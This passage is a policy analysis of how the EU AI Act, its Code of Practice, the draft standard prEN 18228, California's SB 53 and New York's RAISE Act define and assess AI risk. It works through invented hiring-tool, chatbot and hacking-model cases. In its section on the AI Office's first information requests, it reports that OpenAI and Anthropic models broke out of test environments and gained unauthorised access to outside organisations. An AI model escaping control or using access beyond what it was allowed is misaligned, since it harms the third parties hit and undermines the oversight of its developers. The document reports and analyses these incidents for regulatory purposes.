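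The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. This commitment is stronger than the one in Anthropic's current policy, which makes an exception for when a rival is careless. But the Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. The signatory writes its own criteria and must justify how they ensure that the risk is acceptable.

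The probability estimate could also matter very little. A provider has to take it into account, but can define every tier by capability alone. Suppose a provider estimates a 2% yearly chance that its model contributes to a major blackout. It could still conclude that the risk is acceptable because the model is below the relevant tier. A regulator should then ask why the tier permits a 2% chance, since the provider has a duty to justify its criteria.

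The Code gives marginal risk a limited role. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little. The same reasoning would be a poor reason to relax the rest of the assessment, because a developer's customers can still misuse the model.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

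SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of one, will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It has to arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
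- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Precise figures make the law easier to apply but produce some odd results. If a model runs 400 separate ransomware attacks that each destroy $5 million of property, the total is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but that would be harder if 400 unrelated criminals had each used the model once.

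The second route in California's law also leaves out attacks that people supervise, because it covers only those without human oversight. It would therefore exclude an attack on a power company in which a gang directs a model step by step. The EU's Code treats helping such a gang as a central case of cyber offence. California's list includes neither manipulation nor discrimination, however many people the discrimination affects.

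SB 53 excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. This is a marginal-risk test with a sensible baseline. A developer can defend its model by citing a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not by citing a rival's model.

Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law leaves each company to decide most of what its framework promises, and does not forbid the release of a model whose risk is too high.

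### New York nearly set a limit

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Under that version, a court could have decided that a company had accepted too much risk even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

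Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, passed in early 2026, brought the text close to California's. They adopted California's lower floor of more than 50 people, which covers more disasters, and removed the prohibition, the only clause in any of these texts that would have let a judge limit the risk directly. The law applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days.

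| | Interests protected | Numerical floor | Causal route | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society | None | Specific to high-impact capabilities, and able to spread through the value chain | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects |
| Code of Practice | The same | None, but providers set their own tiers | Four compulsory risks, plus any others the provider identifies | Provider's estimate, in words or numbers |
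| SB 53 | Life, bodily safety, property | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, escape from control | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |

None of the laws gives a figure for likelihood. Suppose a model adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. That probability might seem immaterial, but the expected toll is 20 deaths a year, which few people would call immaterial in any other industry. California's floor of 50 does not determine whether such a risk is material, because it applies to the size of the disaster, not the expected toll.

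### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

The EU and California both use training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, ten times higher. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test. For years, models trained with more compute were mostly more capable, so compute was an easy first filter.

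It filters for capability, though, which is only one part of risk. It is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, and more of that can let the same model solve harder problems.

Training compute also becomes a weaker guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, and training a model with dangerous hacking skills takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year. Training a model with the same skills would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in the second year, 2.2 × 10²⁵ in the third and 7.4 × 10²⁴ in the fourth. Such a model would fall below California's threshold after one year and the EU's after three.

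California's SB 53 requires a framework for a developer's "frontier models", which it defines by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore appear to fall outside the law's main duties. Anthropic voluntarily applies its own policy to its models, but the law was supposed to make such protection independent of the company's choice.

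Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Regulators who rely on such estimates would tend to include too many models, which is the safer mistake. But these errors mean that outsiders cannot reliably check a developer's figure, so a compute threshold works only if developers report honestly or the regulator can inspect their records.

The EU is better prepared for this problem. Recital 111 (in Mishcon de Reya's copy) calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability measures. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and the Commission can already designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, starting in 2027. On Kaplan's evidence, raising the EU's threshold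 to 10²⁶ to spare smaller companies would be a mistake unless the Commission first had a reliable capability test to replace it.

### The first information requests

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, although the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice".

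The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission suspects a violation.

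Two incidents from the summer soon tested the rules. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), relying on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

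By late November the Commission had asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

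Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission has a plausible answer in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. On that reading, a company that already sells such models must also consider what its next one might do during development. The Code also provides for risk assessment throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Act covers these incidents.

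SB 53 is clearer here, since its definition includes development and the frameworks it requires must cover a developer's internal use of a model. The difficulty is the minimum level of harm it sets. An escaped agent that breaks into three organisations has evaded control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe the law lists, but the incident is a catastrophe under California law only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer could still have to treat the incident as evidence of a catastrophic risk if a similar escape could foreseeably do that much harm.

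### Who defines the terms in practice

The EU now has a legal definition of systemic risk, a list of risks that providers must assess and a regulator with the power to fine. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office nevertheless has little power over the definitions it enforces. Providers still decide what counts as safe, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions are partly value judgments, but providers present them in safety reports as technical method.

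One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI scored refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The company counted a refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. Under this rule, a model that answers 30 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50 would score 80%, compared with 30% if refusals counted as failures.

| How the tester treats refusals | Score |
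|---|---|
| As successes | 80% |
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| As failures | 30% |

If a risk tier starts at 70%, the model reaches it only under the first method. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But another provider could make the opposite choice, report 30%, and truthfully say that its model had not reached the tier. The AI Office could not compare the two companies' scores without knowing how each had treated refusals.

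Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a standard list of the points at which such judgments arise, and that each provider record what it decided at each point and why. The Office would not dictate the answers. The records would help it notice, at fairly low cost, when one company's choices are consistently more lenient than those of other companies. They would help less when every provider makes the same self-serving choice, because no company would stand out.

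The criticism applies most strongly to the risk tiers and acceptance criteria. It applies less strongly to the choice of harms, since OpenAI must cover manipulation in its EU assessment, even though it left manipulation out of its own framework. The Office can also reject a justification it finds inadequate and, in serious cases, order changes to the model. Whether it will do so depends partly on whether it can check providers' claims. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

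Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter. The report found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 staff supervising these models by 2030.

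## A European standard for AI risk management, 2025 to 2026

Providers of high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool, will work from harmonised standards instead of a code of practice. The draft standard for Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires risk management, is prEN 18228. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, released it for public comment in May 2026. The draft applies a product-safety procedure to people's rights as well as their health. It requires every provider to decide how much risk is acceptable and doesn't set a level itself.

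### Product safety with rights added

According to its introduction, CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is based on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". Its vocabulary fits that description, since the definition of risk cites Guide 51 and other terms come from ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and from a guide for people who write such standards.

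The drafters changed the definition of harm to injury or damage to people's health, or "interference with fundamental rights", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, an online shop's page that reproduces most of the draft's definitions. Damage to property or the environment now counts only when it can lead to one of those. A mower that wrecks a neighbour's greenhouse may still cause harm in this sense, because the EU Charter protects property, but a fuel leak that kills the fish in a pond nobody owns or drinks from probably does not.

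This narrowing came late, since a companion draft from October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), quoted an earlier version in which damage to property or the environment was harm in its own right. The new wording matches Article 9, which covers only health, safety and fundamental rights. But prEN 18228 also copies the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property or the environment. A provider might therefore have to report a kind of damage that it was not required to assess.

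### Two sets of records

The draft's scope excludes "risk faced by organizations". This exclusion also seems to be a late change. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that a revised scope was awaiting approval, and its description of the standard still mentioned possible impacts on organisations and markets.

Annex E of the draft is a one-page informative annex on ISO 31000. Its text is not freely available. The public preview stops at the definition of acceptable risk and gives only the headings of later clauses and annexes. The German standards body sells the full 71-page draft from €173.40.

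The scope alone means that a company needs separate records for the two kinds of risk. Under ISO 31000, the maker of the hiring tool would record possible lawsuits, lost customers and the chance that a better product wins new ones. Under prEN 18228, it would record how the tool could affect applicants. A good result in the first record cannot make up for a bad one in the second. Similarly, a note in the companion draft on quality management states that planning for the risk that the management system itself fails is "different from, and is not to be confused with" managing the risks of an AI system.

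### From criteria to overall residual risk

The draft's headings follow much the same order as those in ISO 14971. An invented case shows roughly how the maker of the hiring tool would work through them.

The company starts by setting risk acceptability criteria, under a policy for which its management is responsible. Suppose it decides that no single cause may lead the tool to reject more than 1% of all qualified applicants, and that all causes together may lead it to reject no more than 2%. Setting the limits before testing matters because a company that has already seen its test results can choose a limit just above them. The draft also provides for updating the criteria, so an assessor should check whether any update followed a bad test.

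The company then identifies hazards, both in the tool's intended purpose and in foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. An employer might misuse the tool by rejecting everyone ranked outside the top fifty without opening their CVs. The draft links hazard and harm through a "risk scenario" and a hazardous situation. For this tool, the hazard could be a model that has learned to treat a gap in employment as a sign of a weak candidate. In the scenario, an employer relies on the model's ranking. The hazardous situation arises when a parent who spent two years at home applies, and the harm is discrimination.

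The next step is to estimate the risk. The probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply each year and 600 of them have such a gap. The tool wrongly marks down a fifth of those 600, or 120 people, and human reviewers correct 40 of these errors. The other 80 people lose their chance of a job.

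In the evaluation step, the company compares this estimate with its criteria. Eighty people are 0.8% of all qualified applicants, which is within the 1% limit. But they are 13% of the applicants with a gap, so a limit for each group would have given the opposite result. The draft's definition of vulnerable groups can include people whose disadvantage is temporary, for example after losing a job. An assessor could reasonably ask why the company chose a criterion that doesn't measure the effect on them separately.

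If a risk is too high, the company has to reduce it. Under Article 9, design changes come first, so the company would retrain the model before relying on extra reviewers or a warning in the manual. It then verifies that the measures work and evaluates the residual risk.

The last evaluation covers all the residual risks together. Suppose the tool also wrongly rejects 0.7% of applicants because of translated CVs and 0.9% because of unusual layouts. Each rate is acceptable on its own, but if no applicant falls into more than one category, the rates add up to 2.4%, or 240 people, and the tool fails the overall limit of 2%. After the sale, the company must keep collecting information and act on it.

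ISO 14971 has a separate step for weighing a device's benefits against a residual risk that exceeds the criteria. The headings of prEN 18228 include no such step, which is consistent with the negotiators' decision to leave Parliament's clause on benefits out of Article 9. A provider might still consider benefits when it writes its criteria. But if its tool fails them, the provider has no obvious place to argue that faster hiring outweighs 240 wrongful rejections.

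### Interference as a kind of harm

The draft defines interference as an "impairment of the protection provided" by a right. It requires no injury, financial loss or distress. Reading someone's private information without consent is an interference even if nothing else happens, and so is covert surveillance that its target never discovers. Providers may consider how people perceive an effect on their rights, but those perceptions are not decisive. The definition fills a gap in the AI Act, which never defines "harm".

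The chain from hazard to harm is harder to apply to rights. An engineer can intervene between exposure to a mower blade and an injury, but with a camera that stores pictures, exposure and harm are the same event. The provider therefore has to change the hazard itself, for example by deleting each picture as soon as the mower has used it to steer.

Severity then becomes the main part of the estimate, and the draft doesn't require a number for it. The version quoted in October 2025 listed what to consider when a right was at stake, including the strength of the harm, how many people it reached, whether anyone could remedy it and whether it affected people under 18. The May 2026 definition doesn't include this list. The drafters may have moved it to the clause on estimation or to Annex C, which deals with fundamental rights. If they dropped it, providers would have a very broad definition of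 harm and little help in comparing one interference with a right to another.

A court applying the proportionality test may find that an interference with a right is justified and therefore lawful. The draft counts even a justified interference as harm, so the provider has to consider the justification later. It probably does this when setting acceptability criteria, since part of Annex C is about setting criteria for interferences with rights. But the provider has to set those criteria before it knows much about its customers. If it sells a fraud-detection program to three hundred councils, each may have a different reason for using it and different alternatives. The provider can exclude some uses and limit what data the program collects, but it can hardly judge in advance whether a particular council needs the program.

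The draft also distinguishes qualified rights, which the law sometimes allows others to limit, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit "under any circumstances". Freedom from torture is the usual example. Suppose a government uses a program to help assess 200,000 asylum claims, and its errors send one applicant in 100,000, or two people, back to be tortured. Allowing this rate would mean accepting violations of an absolute right in advance, but a criterion of zero would rule out any program that can influence a refusal. A rule limiting the program's role might work better than either criterion, for example by allowing it to speed up approvals but never to support a refusal. An informative annex can recommend such a rule but cannot require it.

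Some rights, such as protection from discrimination under employment law, bind private companies directly, and others bind only the state. The draft defines both kinds, but its definition of harm covers interference with any fundamental right, so a provider cannot leave a right out of its analysis just because nobody could sue a private company over it.

### Who decides how much is acceptable

The draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The EU's legislators had already left the level open in Article 9, and the Commission did the same in its standardisation request. Teichmann expected standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time, but in this draft, at least, the standards bodies leave the decision to the company that sells the system. Gasiola and colleagues had observed that the Act also leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to providers and deployers,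 because its criteria are often abstract.

The minutes of JTC 21's working groups are not public, so it is hard to tell which members wanted this. The best argument for flexibility is the range of systems the standard has to cover. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable in a program that sorts job applications for human readers and disastrous in one that controls a power grid. Medical device makers have also set their own criteria under ISO 14971 for years.

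Critics of the standards bodies make another argument. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a position paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, asked legislators to limit harmonised standards to technical matters such as performance, documentation and procedure, because EDRi did not want standards bodies to interpret fundamental rights. EDRi was not defending companies' discretion, but its argument is a good reason for a committee of technical experts not to decide that 2% of qualified applicants may lose their chance of a job.

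The objections mostly concern what happens when nobody else sets the level either. Suppose a second company sells an identical hiring tool, with the same 2.4% rate of wrongful rejection, but has set its overall limit at 5%. The first company has to improve its tool while the second can sell at once, even though both have followed the procedure. If the EU cites the standard in its present form, both could also claim a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers. An authority that thought 5% too high would have to prove it without a figure in the Act or the standard to point to.

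For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, providers assess their own compliance. Where an outside body does the assessment, fundamental rights will be a new kind of challenge for it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

The draft puts some limits on providers. Like Guide 51, it defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", so a company is not supposed to judge risk by its own preferences. The provider's criteria must be "objective", and Annex D covers the evidence for them. The draft also describes consultation as useful when a provider defines its criteria, and allows groups such as charities and consumer organisations to represent the people affected.

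These limits improve the procedure for judging risk more than they settle what level of risk is acceptable. Evidence might show that the tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants and that human recruiters wrongly reject 6%, but it cannot show that either rate is acceptable. A 5% limit is objective in that anyone can check whether the tool meets it, but choosing 5% is still a value judgment. Consultation has a similar weakness. *Inclusive AI governance*, a 2023 discussion paper on the Act from the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that wider participation was unlikely to provide the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the Act's essential requirements. It also proposed new institutional arrangements.

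The comparison with medical devices is only partly reassuring. Unlike most patients, rejected applicants get no benefit in return for the risk. Device makers can also often compare a new product with the record of older ones, but few companies have published figures for wrongful rejection.

It therefore seems right to leave numbers out of a standard that covers every high-risk system, but this does not mean that each provider should be the first, and often the only, one to decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could set limits for particular uses. The Act also lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if a harmonised standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider could depart from them only if it justified its own solution as at least equivalent. A more modest step would be to make providers publish their criteria,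 so that customers and regulators could see that one company allows 2% and another 5%.

### Comment rounds and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC opened the enquiry, their formal round of comments and voting, on 7 May 2026. Each national standards body collects comments in its own country. The Greek round ran until 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Finnish body, SFS, took comments until 9 July, and the Lithuanian round ran until 14 July, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Germany's standards body withdrew an English-only edition and published a bilingual one, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a much later comment period, from 11 September to 11 November.

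As of December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft and gives no presumption of conformity. iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, but that could slip. The companion standard on quality management, for example, failed its first enquiry in January 2026, when too few national bodies voted for it, and received 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published it later that year.

The text's only compulsory reference to another standard also needs updating. It is to a single draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed three separate drafts on those subjects.

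The first edition may not address commenters' objections. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards, which they hoped to have ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If an enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline when the comments concern wording, but it is less suitable for an objection to the standard's central choice, because companies could rely on the first edition for years before a second appears.

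CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025. In mid-2026 EU legislators adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's research service names the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The regulation also added prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026.

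The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of providers, but the point about time is also fair for people who think it demands too little, since a delay does not determine how much risk is acceptable. The delay does have practical value, though. If prEN 18228 appears in March 2027, providers of listed systems will have about eight months to apply it before their duties begin. Under the old timetable, their duties would have begun before the standard was available.

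The standard also has to pass a review by the European Commission. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it would check whether the AI standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection" for the Act's essential requirements. A standard that sets no acceptable levels of risk guarantees a procedure more clearly than a level of protection. But the Commission could argue that a standard specifying the steps is enough, because Article 9 itself mainly requires a procedure.

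### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commission's reply was part of a European Ombudsman inquiry into how the standards are made. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint that July from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group complained that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to reveal who sits on JTC 21 or whose interests those people represent. The group also argued that large technology companies dominate the work. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes and working documents to be public.

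Corporate Europe Observatory based its legal argument on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards on toy safety. The Observatory concluded that the drafting of standards should also be as open as lawmaking is required to be. That goes further than the rulings, which concerned finished standards, but the reasoning is easy to follow, because by the time a parent can read a finished toy standard, it is too late to object to a lenient limit.

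The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the result, but not for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Yet when the group asked for experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Officials who attend the meetings presumably know a good deal about who takes part, but outsiders cannot obtain that information by requesting documents if the Commission holds none.

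The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness. The request is not binding, but if the Commission acts on it, outsiders may be able to find out who argued for leaving acceptable risk levels out of the next AI standards, and whether those people work for companies that will set the levels themselves.

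## Which harms are assessed under the rules of late 2026

Setting an acceptable level of risk helps only if somebody has to assess the harm in question. Suppose three products are on the market in December 2026. The hiring tool wrongly rejects some qualified applicants. A companion chatbot, which talks with its users as a friend might, has many distressed teenagers among them. A frontier model can help criminals break into computer networks.

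### Three products under seven sets of rules

The table shows whether each set of rules covers each product's main harm, who makes the first assessment, and how likelihood and benefits affect that assessment.

| Rules | Hiring tool | Companion chatbot | Hacking model | First assessor | Does likelihood matter? | Can benefits offset harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | No | Yes | Yes, if people or property suffer | Manufacturer or drafting committee | Yes | Not in the estimate |
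| ISO 31000 | If it affects the firm's objectives | If it affects the firm's objectives | If it affects the firm's objectives | The organisation | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR and other rights law | Yes | Partly | Partly | Organisation that uses the data | Less than in safety law | Only as a justification |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually not | No | Provider | Yes | Not in the estimate |
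| Code of Practice | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Model's developer | Yes, but risk tiers can leave it out | Not in the definition |
| SB 53 | No | No | Some attacks | Model's developer | Risk must be "foreseeable and material" | Not in the definition |
| Developers' frameworks | Rarely | No | At OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Model's developer | Little | At Anthropic |

Recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so from December 2027 the hiring tool's provider will have to assess the risk of discrimination. Until then the GDPR matters more, because it probably requires an employer to do an impact assessment before using the tool. Unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if it is unlikely or the tool makes hiring faster.

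Guide 51 does not cover the tool because a lost job is not an injury. SB 53 does not cover it either. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts catastrophes with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Developers' frameworks mostly leave the tool out too, although NVIDIA's list of risks includes large-scale discrimination, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

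It is harder to say which rules cover the chatbot's harms. A suicide is harm under Guide 51, and a company that followed the guide would have to consider teenagers as foreseeable users. But the guide advises people who write standards and does not bind a company that sells a chatbot. The GDPR does bind the company, since teenagers tell the chatbot about their health. However, a GDPR assessment mainly concerns what happens to their data, and a chatbot that keeps every conversation secure can still respond disastrously to a user in crisis.

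Companionship is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. As appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* explains, chatbots normally come under the Act's transparency duties, so providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine. The provider would have more duties if the chatbot inferred emotions from users' faces or voices, because emotion recognition is on the high-risk list. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban might apply to a chatbot that made teenagers dependent on it, but it does not require the maker of an ordinary chatbot to estimate how often conversations end badly.

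The model underneath the chatbot may be subject to the Code of Practice, which mentions public mental health as a risk to consider. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code's drafters took fundamental rights off the core list because a model's developer cannot know all its later uses, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible. This division of responsibility works for the hiring tool, whose provider has to manage risk under the Act, but works badly for the chatbot, whose seller has hardly any duty under it to assess risk.

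Some US states have required particular safeguards instead. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and responding to comments about suicide or self-harm, according to the technology site Built In. A Colorado law will require chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services from January 2027, the Miami Herald reports. A company needs these safeguards however small it estimates the risk to be, and it cannot avoid them by arguing that its chatbot comforts more people than it harms.

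Rules for frontier AI are meant for products like the hacking model, although Anthropic's framework has no threshold for it. Under the GDPR, the organisation whose data the criminals want has to do much of the work, because it must keep that data secure.

Analysts can try to estimate how likely such attacks are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divided a ransomware scenario into risk factors and collected estimates from human experts and from language models that simulated experts. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. This is decent evidence that the method gives repeatable figures, but it doesn't show that the figures are accurate. The human experts' estimates also rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could perform, while the models' estimates did not always do so.

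A model that finds security flaws can also help defenders repair them. Most of the definitions in the table do not include that benefit, though a developer could consider it when writing its acceptance criteria under the Code.

Under ISO 31000, any of the three harms can count if it affects the organisation's objectives, for example by leading to lawsuits. Deseret News (2026) carried a headline about seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had a role in suicide deaths.

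### Sixty deaths, one at a time or all at once

Suppose distressed teenagers have 30 million conversations a year with the chatbot, and one in 500,000 leads to a suicide that would not otherwise have happened. That makes 60 deaths a year, in 60 separate conversations. Suppose also that a criminal tells the frontier model to attack a hospital network. Working unsupervised, the model shuts the network down overnight, and 60 patients die.

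A count of deaths treats an attack that kills 60 people as equal to a chatbot's toll of 60 deaths a year. A harm-based assessment made in advance would rate the chatbot much higher if the attack was unlikely. If such an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected toll is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 deaths a year, compared with the chatbot's 60.

SB 53 reverses the order. Deaths and injuries count as a catastrophe only if "a single incident" kills or injures more than 50 people and the model did one of the things on the law's list. The hospital attack meets both conditions, because 60 people die in one incident and nobody is supervising the model. The chatbot seems to meet neither. Each conversation is a separate incident with one death, and talking to a teenager is not a cyberattack, help with a weapon or an escape from control. A lawyer would also struggle to show that the conversation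 would have been murder or assault if a human had conducted it. A developer may therefore have to assess the hospital attack, with an expected 0.6 deaths a year, but not the chatbot, with an expected 60.

Changing one fact at a time shows the effect of each condition. If the model attacks 60 clinics on different days and one patient dies at each, no single incident is large enough. If a gang directs the hospital attack step by step, the attack is no longer on the list. If a faulty update makes the chatbot give lethal advice to 60 teenagers on the same evening, a court might call that one incident, but the conversations still don't match anything on the list. Without the words "single incident", the rules would therefore cover the clinic attacks but still not the chatbot conversations.

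New York's amended RAISE Act should cover the same harms as California's law, because the definition quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) follows California's wording.

California's reporting rules also treat the two products differently. Under the text published by AGORA (2025), an archive of AI legislation, a developer must report a single death resulting from loss of control of a frontier model, but need not report 60 suicides if the model stayed under control, nobody stole it and it did not deceive its developer.

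Both sets of deaths can count under the EU's Code. A developer must assess cyber offence whether or not a person directs the attack, and must report any death its model led to, so the chatbot could lead to 60 reports. A separate company that sells the chatbot has no matching duty. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act's duty to report incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, and that their reports go to the authorities, not the public.

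Neither event would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, which defines it as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The framework could still require safeguards against the hospital attack, because it bases safeguards on what a model can do, and a model able to shut down one hospital network might be able to shut down many. The framework has no category for emotional dependence.

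Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined catastrophic risk with harm to children, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. The Illinois bill, posted on the state's General Assembly website, defines both catastrophic risk and a "child safety incident", which can be the death or injury of one minor. The Utah bill would have required developers to publish child protection plans, with a $1 million penalty for a first violation. The Utah and Tennessee bills failed in 2026, according to Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

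The *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would require a chatbot to pass a state-overseen evaluation before release, instead of leaving the first assessment to the company. The evaluation would cover at least five kinds of harm to minors. The mental health category includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and emotional dependency. Complying with industry standards would not be enough to prove that the company had taken the necessary care.

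### How consistently people classify systems

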